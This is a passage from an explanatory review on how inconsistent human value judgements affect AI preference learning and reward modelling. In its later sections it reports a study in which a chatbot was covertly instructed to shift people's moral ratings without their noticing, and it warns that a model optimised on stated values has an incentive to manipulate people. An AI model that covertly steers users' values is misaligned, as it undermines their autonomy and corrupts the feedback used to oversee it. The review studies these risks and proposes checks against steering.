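Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people's answers vary. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they changed fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

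A better explanation is that these decisions were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, then used those weights to score both patients. People's answers were less stable when the two scores were closer, as the model predicts (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43 on controversial pairs).

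The larger successor, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), reports on 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, including time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and clearly more often when the features were evenly split.

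Keswani and colleagues also tested whether the way people made decisions had changed. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, used the models to predict answers for 10,000 random pairs, and measured how well the predictions for the same person agreed across sessions, corrected for chance. Agreement was slightly lower between sessions that were further apart in time (correlation −0.12).

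Models fitted to only 60 answers will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by simulating participants who followed fixed rules without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88 to 90% of pairs, while those fitted to real participants agreed on 80 to 85%. So more than half of the apparent change would have shown up in someone who never changed their mind.

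People with less stable judgements were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared people below the median on both kinds of stability with people above it on both. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of these extra errors are unavoidable, because if a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that sees only the question can't be expected to be right more often than that. But for the less stable group, the network's errors also became more frequent as time passed after training, in three of the four sessions used for training. Random variation alone wouldn't cause that increase, so some of these people's judgements had probably changed.

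### Other questions, similar wavering

Laypeople changed their answers about invented patients in the kidney studies, and people also change their ratings of the dilemmas that philosophers use, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save five. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 participants rated six of these dilemmas on a seven-point scale and rated them again about a week later. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Those that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so few were small shifts around the midpoint.

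Experts' judgements also change over time. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that when experts rescored business proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of their scores were unchanged. However, an exact match is a strict test, and the whole study had only nine experts.

The closest evidence on users comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. By the arithmetic above, a response stability of about 0.8 would produce 68% agreement. Participants could also say that two answers were about the same, so some of the changes may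 have been from a preference to a tie. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people's judgements aren't much steadier when the answers are to their own questions.

### Do people know their own priorities?

A developer could avoid some of this trouble by asking people directly what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who completed all five sessions how important each feature was to them, then compared their answers with the importance inferred from their choices.

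The gap was largest for the people with the most stable answers, who based their decisions on very few features but reported that several more had mattered. People with unstable answers used many features and reported using many. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the features or people's written descriptions of their strategy. Still, the study found no sign that people who choose consistently describe their priorities more accurately.

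It's also unclear whether a system should learn the values people show in their choices or the ones they say they hold. Suppose someone choosing between pairs of patients decides almost entirely by years of life gained, but says that a patient's children matter too. They may be wrong about how they decide, or they may be right about what they value but have taken a shortcut by the fortieth pair.

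Lin and colleagues tried to use experts' explanations to help a model predict how they would score proposals. They gave the model each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The experts had written their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. But the researchers inserted this information by editing the model's weights, a technique developed for correcting single facts, which may work poorly for a paragraph of criteria.

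### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Psychologists have also tested how well people know their own choices. In the first experiment on what they call choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice with features found only in the face they had rejected.

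Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this to the annotation of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early data set. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants did not point out 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

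In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Such clear inventions were a minority, however. Wu had language models compare each justification with both answers, and then checked the results by hand:

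| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

More than a third of the time, people still described the answer they had picked but didn't mention that another one was on the screen.

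People who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs, swapped eight choices per person, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked which choices had been swapped. Counting both kinds of report, people identified 92% of the swaps. They rarely picked a photograph that hadn't been swapped, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people said nothing throughout, and nine of them explained that they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. A chance to win money made no difference to how often people spoke up.

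Photographs are easier to remember than two paragraphs of chatbot prose, so the true rate of blindness in Wu's study could still be high. Wu argues that for training, it doesn't matter whether annotators fail to notice a wrong label or notice it and say nothing. That's true if the label is already wrong, but the experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels, or any other share, are wrong. Its participants made their choices before the swap, and nobody secretly swaps answers in ordinary annotation. The experiment does show that many people don't hold a choice between two unfamiliar texts firmly enough to defend it a few seconds later.

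### How many wrong labels does it take?

To find out how wrong labels affect training, Wu reversed a share of the labels in the same data set (about 160,000 pairs) and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved with 16.3% wrong labels in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% in a model with 2 billion.

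Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have noticed little wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted scores then differ by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points. Now reverse a random 20% of the labels. The share in favour of A becomes

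0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the gap shrinks to log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points. The signal has more than halved, but A still scores higher, so the model still gets this pair right. Random reversals can't put B ahead, given enough data, until they reach half of all labels.

A smaller gap isn't always harmful, since a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. But the corrupted reward models were also worse at picking good answers. Wu used each one to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from.

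The effect of wrong labels also depended on which pairs they were in. When 30% of labels were reversed, most of the signal survived if the errors were in the clearest pairs, but almost none did if they were in the closest ones. People waver most on close pairs, so this looks like a problem for annotation.

Inconsistent judgements may be less of a problem than they appear. When an annotator prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday because the two are about equally good, neither label is wrong, and the reward model should learn a small gap between their scores. Wu's reversals were deliberate errors, so we can't use them to measure how much damage ordinary wavering does, which depends on why people waver.

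### Would users defend their own corrections?

Wu's participants were judging strangers' requests and had no stake in the answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested people on their own moral views in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the other half rated statements on current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail. The participants then read some of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. By then, a slip of paper had come unstuck from the questionnaire, which reversed the meaning of two statements.

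People noticed 41% of the reversals at once, or 47% counting those who said later that something had felt wrong. Both figures are far above the 9% in Wu's study. People were also more likely to notice when they had given a more extreme rating. These results fit the idea that people keep better track of what they care about, but the two studies differ in other ways. In the park, an experimenter stood beside the participant and repeated the supposed opinion back ("so you do agree that ..."), whereas Wu's participants typed alone at a computer.

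People also missed reversals of their own moral views, including 31% of those where their original rating had been at the very end of the scale, and 53% of people argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest. The title of *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* indicates that a personal connection to the choice made no difference in those age groups.

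A user's correction differs from both of these tasks. The woman with the condolence letter had to notice the phrase, decide it was wrong and think of something better. Part of her reason was that her colleague was not religious, and the parts of a correction that rest on such facts are probably quite stable from week to week. Her sense that the letter needed something warmer than "at this difficult time" might depend more on her mood that evening.

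None of these studies had people correct the same piece of work twice, so nobody knows how often they would make the same change. A developer could easily test this by showing volunteers one of their old requests and the original draft a few weeks later, then comparing their new edits with the old ones.

### Noise, second thoughts and preferences made on the spot

Suppose that three people answer the same question six times over three weeks: should a condolence letter mention heaven?

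| Person | Answers in order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes, no, no, yes, no, yes | Often tired, and clicked without much thought |
| Second | Yes, yes, yes, no, no, no | Went to a funeral after the third answer and changed their mind |
| Third | Yes, no, yes, no, yes, no | Said yes when the question mentioned comfort, and no when it mentioned the reader's beliefs |

All three have a response stability of 0.5, but a developer should treat them differently.

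If someone has a real preference but answers inconsistently, more answers will reveal it, because random slips tend to cancel out. If they have no preference, averaging produces a meaningless number, and the developer should give those answers little or no weight. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in the PRISM data who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Those scores are unlikely to reflect a real preference.

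The second person has reconsidered, so the developer should use the later answers and drop the earlier ones. Averaging the two would record this person as undecided about something they have settled. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note, philosophers welcome changes of moral judgement that come from reflection or discussion, and object only to those that happen for no reason.

The third person shows preference construction, which means forming a preference while answering the question rather than reporting one already held. Psychologists have known for decades that wording can cause this. People choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive an operation than when they hear that 10% die. In a data set of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.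 The remedy is to improve the question, for instance by mentioning both comfort and the reader's beliefs, or to record the answer along with its context. The context matters because someone can, without contradiction, want heaven mentioned to comfort a believer but not in a letter to an atheist.

Choosing can also form a preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that when experimenters secretly give people the option they rejected as if it were the one they chose, people can come to like it better.

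Ghafouri and colleagues tried to estimate how common each cause is. They took 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to the lack of any real preference, 32% to preference construction, 9% to mistakes such as careless reading, and the one remaining case to a genuine view that was still taking shape. These percentages can't be generalised to all annotations, because the cases were picked for being inconsistent. The researchers also had to interpret what each rating was about to categorise it.

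They also found that inconsistency can bias the combined result. In the harm ratings, the more inconsistent half of the annotators scored requests about 13 points lower on the 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistency doesn't make annotators right, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think.

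The causes are hard to tell apart in practice. Many of the steadier participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case a system should learn from their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the late ones. The choices look the same either way. Even a clean switch like the second person's can be chance. Someone answering by coin toss would give three identical answers followed by three opposite ones about 3% of the time, or about 13 people in a group of 404.

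Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. This is sensible, but the swapping experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for something they never chose. A reason is more convincing if it points to something others can check, such as a funeral or a newly learned fact, or if it correctly predicts the person's next choice.

Lasting changes in people's moral judgements can also come from outside persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, towards strictness or leniency, and had moved further two weeks later. Their ratings of scenarios they discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change. The participants didn't realise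 that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. A developer who always trusted people's latest answers would treat these changes as reconsidered judgements, and would train the next model on opinions produced by the previous one.

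## How can reported value judgements be made more consistent and reliable?

People give inconsistent answers for several reasons, and the remedies require very different amounts of effort from them. Software can adjust someone's ratings with no extra work from that person, whereas an interview about their values takes about 15 minutes. Longer methods can reveal more about a person, but they also create more chances to change the person's mind.

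### Adjusting for how people use a scale

Two people can give different scores to express the same judgement. One might give a poor draft 6 out of 10 and a good one 9, while another gives the same drafts 2 and 6. A system that takes the numbers literally will rate the first person's poor draft as highly as the second person's good one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons avoid this problem but don't show how much better one draft is than another.

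Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, compared the two kinds of rating. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips, each of one movement by a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers clicked "good" or "bad" for each clip, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't tell them that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred.

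| Kind of rating | Repeated clips that got a matching rating |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same score | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

Requiring exact matches is too strict, because someone who gives a clip 7 and later 8 has hardly changed their mind. If differences of up to two points count as agreement, the scores are as consistent as the clicks. Even with this margin, someone scoring at random would agree with their earlier score only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for someone clicking at random.

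The workers' standards also drifted. In the second half, 74 of the 90 gave noticeably higher or lower ratings on average, and most of those 74 had become more generous.

Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY to deal with such differences. It sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group. Among the first 20 scores, those above the person's average go into the good group and the rest into the bad one. Each later score goes into whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. A score then gets extra weight if it is extreme for its group, and less weight if it lies towards the other group. A 6 can therefore count as a bad score from a generous rater and a good score from a strict one.

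The researchers trained a separate robot model on each person's ratings and ran each model ten times on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Models trained on the adjusted scores averaged 4.2 points more than models trained on clicks and 5.1 more than models trained on raw scores, so the finer scale helped only after the adjustment.

STEADY assumes that each person has seen both good and bad behaviour. If someone liked every draft and scored them all between 8 and 10, it would treat the 8s as complaints. STEADY also corrects only how people express a judgement. In the button task everyone wanted the same thing, but no rescaling can show whether a person who gives a letter a score of 7 cares more about warmth or brevity.

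Asking someone the same question several times and using their majority answer takes a little more of their time but can make the result more consistent. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. Repetition helps less on close calls. If they give their usual answer only 60% of the time, three answers raise the figure to 65% and five to 68%. These figures also assume that slips are independent, but most of the workers in Yu and colleagues' study had drifted by the second showing.

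### Asking only where choices and reasons conflict

When people explain a choice, a system can compare the explanation with the choice and ask about any conflict. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, using a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 wrote at least one reason. Annotators had labelled each reason with the values it expressed, such as cost-effectiveness or self-determination.

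The method starts from a table in which a 1 means that a value is relevant to a policy. Suppose that, in an invented survey with three policies, someone gives 50 points to a solar park, 30 to insulation grants and 20 to wind turbines. Each value's total is the sum of the points given to the policies it is relevant to.

| Value | Solar park (50) | Insulation grants (30) | Wind turbines (20) | Total |
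|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Fairness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Landscape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

This person puts cost first when choosing, but never mentions it and justifies every choice by fairness. They say that renters can buy a share of the solar park, the grants go to poor families first, and every village gets a turbine.

Liscio and colleagues give the reasons priority over the choices because they think people who value something will treat it as a reason when they decide. Wherever a reason mentions fairness, the software looks for values that ranked above fairness based on the choices. It treats those values as irrelevant to that policy and changes their 1 to a 0. Cost falls from 100 to 0, and the new order is fairness (80), landscape (20), cost (0).

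Putting fairness first seems right, but the rest of the correction goes too far. The person mentioned neither cost nor landscape, and landscape now ranks above cost only because it started below fairness, so the software had no conflict to resolve. The person may also have left out cost because it seemed too obvious to write down.

The original ranking wasn't trustworthy either. In the real survey, the table marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so ranking values by choices alone put it first or joint first for every participant, however they divided their points.

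To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Both evaluators judged 269 of the same comparisons and agreed on only 45% of them. Where they agreed, a method that combined choices with reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as a method that used choices alone. Using reasons alone worked nearly as well as combining the two. But the evaluators had read the same reasons, so a match with their judgement is weak evidence of what the participants valued.

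Software could also ask people what they meant instead of assuming that their reasons are right. To decide whom to ask first, Liscio and colleagues measured the distance between each person's two rankings:

d = ½ Σ |x_choices(j, k) − x_reasons(j, k)|

The sum covers every ordered pair of values, j and k. For each ranking, x is 1 if value j is above value k, −1 if below and 0 if tied. In the example, cost ranks above fairness in the choices and below it in the reasons, which adds 2 to the distance. Cost also ranks above landscape in the choices, but the two are tied in the reasons because neither is mentioned, which adds 1. Fairness ranks above landscape in both, which adds nothing, so the distance is 3 out of a possible 6.

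The researchers simulated asking people questions by revealing the annotators' labels for the chosen people's reasons, then trained a language model on those labels to recognise values in everyone else's reasons. Choosing the most inconsistent people first, those whose two rankings were furthest apart, worked no better than choosing people at random. One cause may be that the software kept choosing people who had given few reasons to learn from. Someone who writes very little leaves most values tied, which makes their two rankings look far apart.

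The survey was already over, so nobody could reply or reconsider. A live question might still help the person who answers it, even if it doesn't help the software understand anyone else.

### Reflecting with an AI interviewer

People who are asked about a conflict may still have to work out their answer. For such people, Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a chat system that learns what one person means by a word such as "respectful". In their first study, people judged a software agent that collected apples on a small grid, where it and three other agents each had their own orchard.

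The conversation has two loops. In the first, which Blair and colleagues call the preference construction loop, the software groups similar recordings of the agent and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person says whether the agent was respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is using, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggests others to consider, such as whether the agent picked up litter or took its neighbours' apples. If the person's idea of respect changes, they can go back and explain the recordings again.

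In the second loop, the uncertainty reduction loop, the language model reads the conversation so far and predicts how the person would judge new recordings. For a recording τ, it gives a probability p₁ to "respectful" and p₀ to "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p₁(τ) − p₀(τ)|

U is 0.9 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.02 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. The software asks the person about the recording with the highest U and adds the explanation to the conversation. It repeats this until the highest U is below a set limit.

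This produces a personal reward model without training a new network. To score a new recording, the language model receives it along with the whole conversation. The score is 1 if the model assigns "respectful" a higher probability than the other label, and 0 otherwise.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo defined respect for the apple-picking agent. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each person went through each loop at most once and then labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test the models and the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison.

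| | Respectful agent, 21 people | Self-driving car, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.336 | 0.460 |
| Personal reward model with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(Fleiss' kappa is a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people. The percentages show how often each model gave the person's own label. In the first study they are balanced so that a model can't score well by always giving the commoner label.)

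Reflection improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second study had only nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. People disagreed a good deal about respect. They used 12 different features to judge it, and only one pair used the same set. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, even with 630 of them.

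Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, and on those the ordinary networks did better than the dialogue. The network that reached 79% had an advantage because it received each dilemma as a list of numbers describing who would be harmed. A network that learned from pictures scored 67% with one person's labels and 77% with everyone's.

Blair and colleagues point out that their method needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it didn't save people time. The conversation took about 16 minutes in the first study, while giving 30 labels would have taken about 8 minutes at the speed people worked. In the second, the conversation took over 18 minutes, and 7 minutes of labelling would have produced a better model. The extra time was worthwhile only where people disagreed about what the word meant.

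It's also unclear how much of the gain came from clearer thinking. According to an earlier version of the paper, Blair, Larson and Law (2024), *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, the comparison model used only what people had said before they reflected, so it had less information about them. The researchers didn't ask anyone to label the same scenarios again later, so the studies can't show whether reflection made people's judgements more stable.

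### Which of two values is wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to compare values directly. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and not merely because those things help achieve something else. If you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the check for quiet reflects something you value.

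The researchers recruited 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about an abortion she was considering. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should take into account. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about a choice they had made themselves and what they had focused on when making it. It summarised the answers on a "values card", and 97% of participants ended up with one.

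The software merged cards that meant the same thing. GPT-4 then wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. Value B counts as wiser than value A in a given context if someone who learns to choose by B no longer needs A, because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants thought a parent grew wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, since both serve the child's sense of achievement. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which serves a different good.

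If most participants agree that B is wiser than A, the software draws an arrow from A to B. The resulting network, the moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more, so if people judge A wiser than many other values and D wiser than A, A's high rank raises D's.

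In follow-up questions, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph even if other values ranked above it. The graph also gave weight to experience. As more participants took part, "Informed Autonomy", the value that people who had had or considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

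These results mostly measure whether people accept the process. The graph contained only one small loop in which each value was judged wiser than the last. This suggests that the judgements are coherent, but with 100 arrows among 85 values, there were fairly few chances for loops to form. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to make each move sound like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. One test would be to give half of the participants a story in which the person moves between the same two values in the opposite direction.

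The chatbot interviewer could also be pushy. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a participant opposed to abortion received a card stating that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, even though the project was meant to produce shared guidance. After a second objection, it asked only about the participant's own chats. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them and ended the interview.

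A reader of the researchers' forum post, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, asked whether the results would change if the process were changed in reasonable ways. The reader also warned that a model trained too hard to score well on people's stated values would have an incentive to manipulate them. The 2024 paper leaves training a model on the graph to later work.

### Reflective equilibrium

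These methods resemble reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgements about particular cases, made calmly and with enough information, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, the person can revise either. For example, someone who believes in always keeping promises, but would break one to drive a neighbour to hospital, might add an exception to the principle. A person who believes in equal treatment but feels uneasy about a foreign job applicant might instead decide that the feeling is a prejudice. The person keeps revising until their principles and judgements fit, and may have to start again when a new case comes up.

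In Blair and colleagues' first loop, the recordings are the cases and the features are the principles. Liscio and colleagues' software carries out only part of Rawls's method, because it finds the conflict but always revises the same side. Klingefjord and colleagues credit other philosophers, chiefly Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. From Taylor they take the idea that a change in a person's values can be an improvement even without an ultimate rule for comparing the old values with the new. Rawls's method doesn't need such a rule either.

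Rawls set aside judgements that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain. Excluding these judgements makes sense for a quarrel between siblings, but it would rule out many users' corrections, since people usually correct a system because they have a stake in the result.

The best-known objection is that a consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong. Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs fit together doesn't justify them unless some were credible to begin with. A bigot could reach equilibrium by giving up the occasional sympathy that conflicts with their other views. Partly for this reason, Rawls later distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which people make the views they already hold consistent, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival views and the arguments for them. An interviewer that suggests alternatives helps people move towards a wide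 equilibrium, but the result then depends a good deal on which alternatives it suggests.

### When the interviewer supplies the answer

A dialogue can make people consistent by steering them all towards the same view. In interviews after the first study by Blair and colleagues, five of the 21 participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to rethink or refine their idea of respect. Reflection is supposed to have this effect, but participants who had been steered could say the same thing. Steering could also raise the accuracy figures, because participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. If the chatbot mentioned litter and someone then began to care about it, the full conversation would predict their labels better than anything they had said beforehand.

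The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* followed almost the same steps an honest interviewer might. It was scripted to restate the event neutrally, ask for the reasons behind the person's rating, offer another perspective and then invite a small adjustment, but never to tell the person outright to raise or lower the rating. Unlike an honest interviewer, it also had a hidden instruction about which way to push the rating.

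An interviewer can also influence people without any such instruction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies give different weight to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and that each company's larger models are further from typical human answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models assign blame differently when a dilemma is told from another point of view, or when they must give the verdict before the explanation. The models were least stable on borderline cases, where people are most likely to want help.

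### Checks for steering

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again after a delay | A temporary shift | Lasting persuasion |
| Ask in new words | An answer that depends on the phrasing | A new view that the person now holds firmly |
| Predict later choices | Stated values that people don't act on | Steering that also changes their choices |
| Have the person review the result | A summary that misrepresents them | Agreement out of politeness or inattention |
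| Compare interviewers | Influence that differs between them | A bias that they share |

Asking people again after a delay is the easiest check to arrange, and it would catch some temporary effects. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had 50 people advise strangers on dilemmas from Reddit, and found that talking with a language model temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal concerns. But the persuasive chatbot's effect lasted at least two weeks, so a short delay wouldn't have exposed it.

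Rewording a question works best if the new version favours the opposite answer. For example, someone who said a condolence letter should avoid religion could later see a letter to a believer and decide whether to add a line about heaven. The two answers may differ, but the person should be able to explain why.

To make prediction a fair test, researchers should collect choices before the dialogue as well as after it. Blair and colleagues could have asked people to label 25 scenarios before and 25 after. A model that had learned a view the person already held should predict both sets about equally well. If it predicted only the later set, the person's view had changed during the conversation. A second group that spent the same time explaining its choices, without suggestions from the chatbot, would help show whether the suggestions had caused the change.

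People readily approve summaries of their values, so researchers need a baseline for judging those endorsements. Klingefjord and colleagues merged similar values cards and asked participants whether the merged version represented them well, and 95% said yes. That figure would be more informative if the researchers had also shown each participant a stranger's card. Some participants would probably have endorsed that card too, since people often accept a swapped answer as their own.

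The most direct way to test whether the interviewer affects people's answers is to compare interviewers. Researchers could assign people at random to chatbots built on different companies' models, or to chatbots that suggest different alternatives. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference in their final answers must come from the interviewer or from chance. If 50% of one group and 60% of another end up favouring the same value, each group needs about 200 people before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At least one other group should talk to a human interviewer or fill in a plain questionnaire, in case all the models lean the same way.

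None of these checks can show that the original answer was better, because a good argument can also change someone's answer. When a check finds a change, a person can at least see what the interviewer said and decide whether it was a good reason to change.

### What could accompany an ordinary correction

The woman who rewrote two sentences of her condolence letter wanted to send it, so any method used alongside her correction to make it more reliable has to be quick.

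Adjusting for a user's habits takes no extra effort from them. Software that rescales people's scores could do something similar with edits, by comparing each edit with how much that person usually changes. Two rewritten sentences would suggest a strong objection from someone who normally sends drafts untouched, but a mild one from someone who rewrites everything. Nobody has tested this, and it would need a safeguard for people who are satisfied with nearly everything they get.

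A developer could also have the assistant occasionally ask her about a conflict. If her notes say that she likes traditional phrasing and she has just cut a traditional phrase, the assistant might ask whether she would cut it from any letter or only from this one. It could use the uncertainty formula from Blair and colleagues to decide when to ask. If it gives each answer a probability of about a half, the question is worth asking, but if it is already 95% sure of one, it should not ask. The wording also matters, because she may agree to a leading question such as "Do you dislike religious language?" just to get on with her day, and the assistant would then apply that answer to every letter she writes.

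Repeated questions would soon tire her, so it is better to ask them of volunteers. A reflective interview takes too long for a single letter. It makes more sense to invite her to one interview about standing decisions, such as how an assistant should handle her family's private messages. The moral graph takes about as long and needs many other people's judgements, so it suits the defaults that a developer sets for everyone.

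## How can corrections and outside labels be combined?

A user will answer only a few questions about her own letter before she loses patience, while a developer can buy thousands of outside labels. Whether combining her answers with outside labels works better than using either alone depends on the kinds of errors each contains.

Suppose that the woman with the condolence letter would rate a draft 7 out of 10 on average if someone could ask her again and again. Call this her true rating. Her single reports vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. Outside annotators' ratings vary just as much, but around an average of 5.5, because the annotators don't know her colleague. (Both sides give ratings here, so only the judge differs.) The expected squared error of an average is

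expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of reports

| Evidence | Bias² | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 outside labels | 2.25 | 0.16 | 2.41 |
| Unlimited outside labels | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| One report by the woman | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two reports by the woman | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A panel of 25 outsiders is more accurate than a single report from her, but no panel, however large, is more accurate than two of her reports, because adding labels reduces the noise but not the bias.

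A weighted average does better than either source. The best weight for her two reports is 2.41 / (2.41 + 2), or about 0.55, which leaves about 0.45 for the outsiders. The error is then

0.55² × 2 + 0.45² × 2.41 ≈ 1.09

After that, unlimited outside labels would lower the error only to 1.06, while a third report from the woman would lower it to 0.86.

### If the woman's reports are biased too

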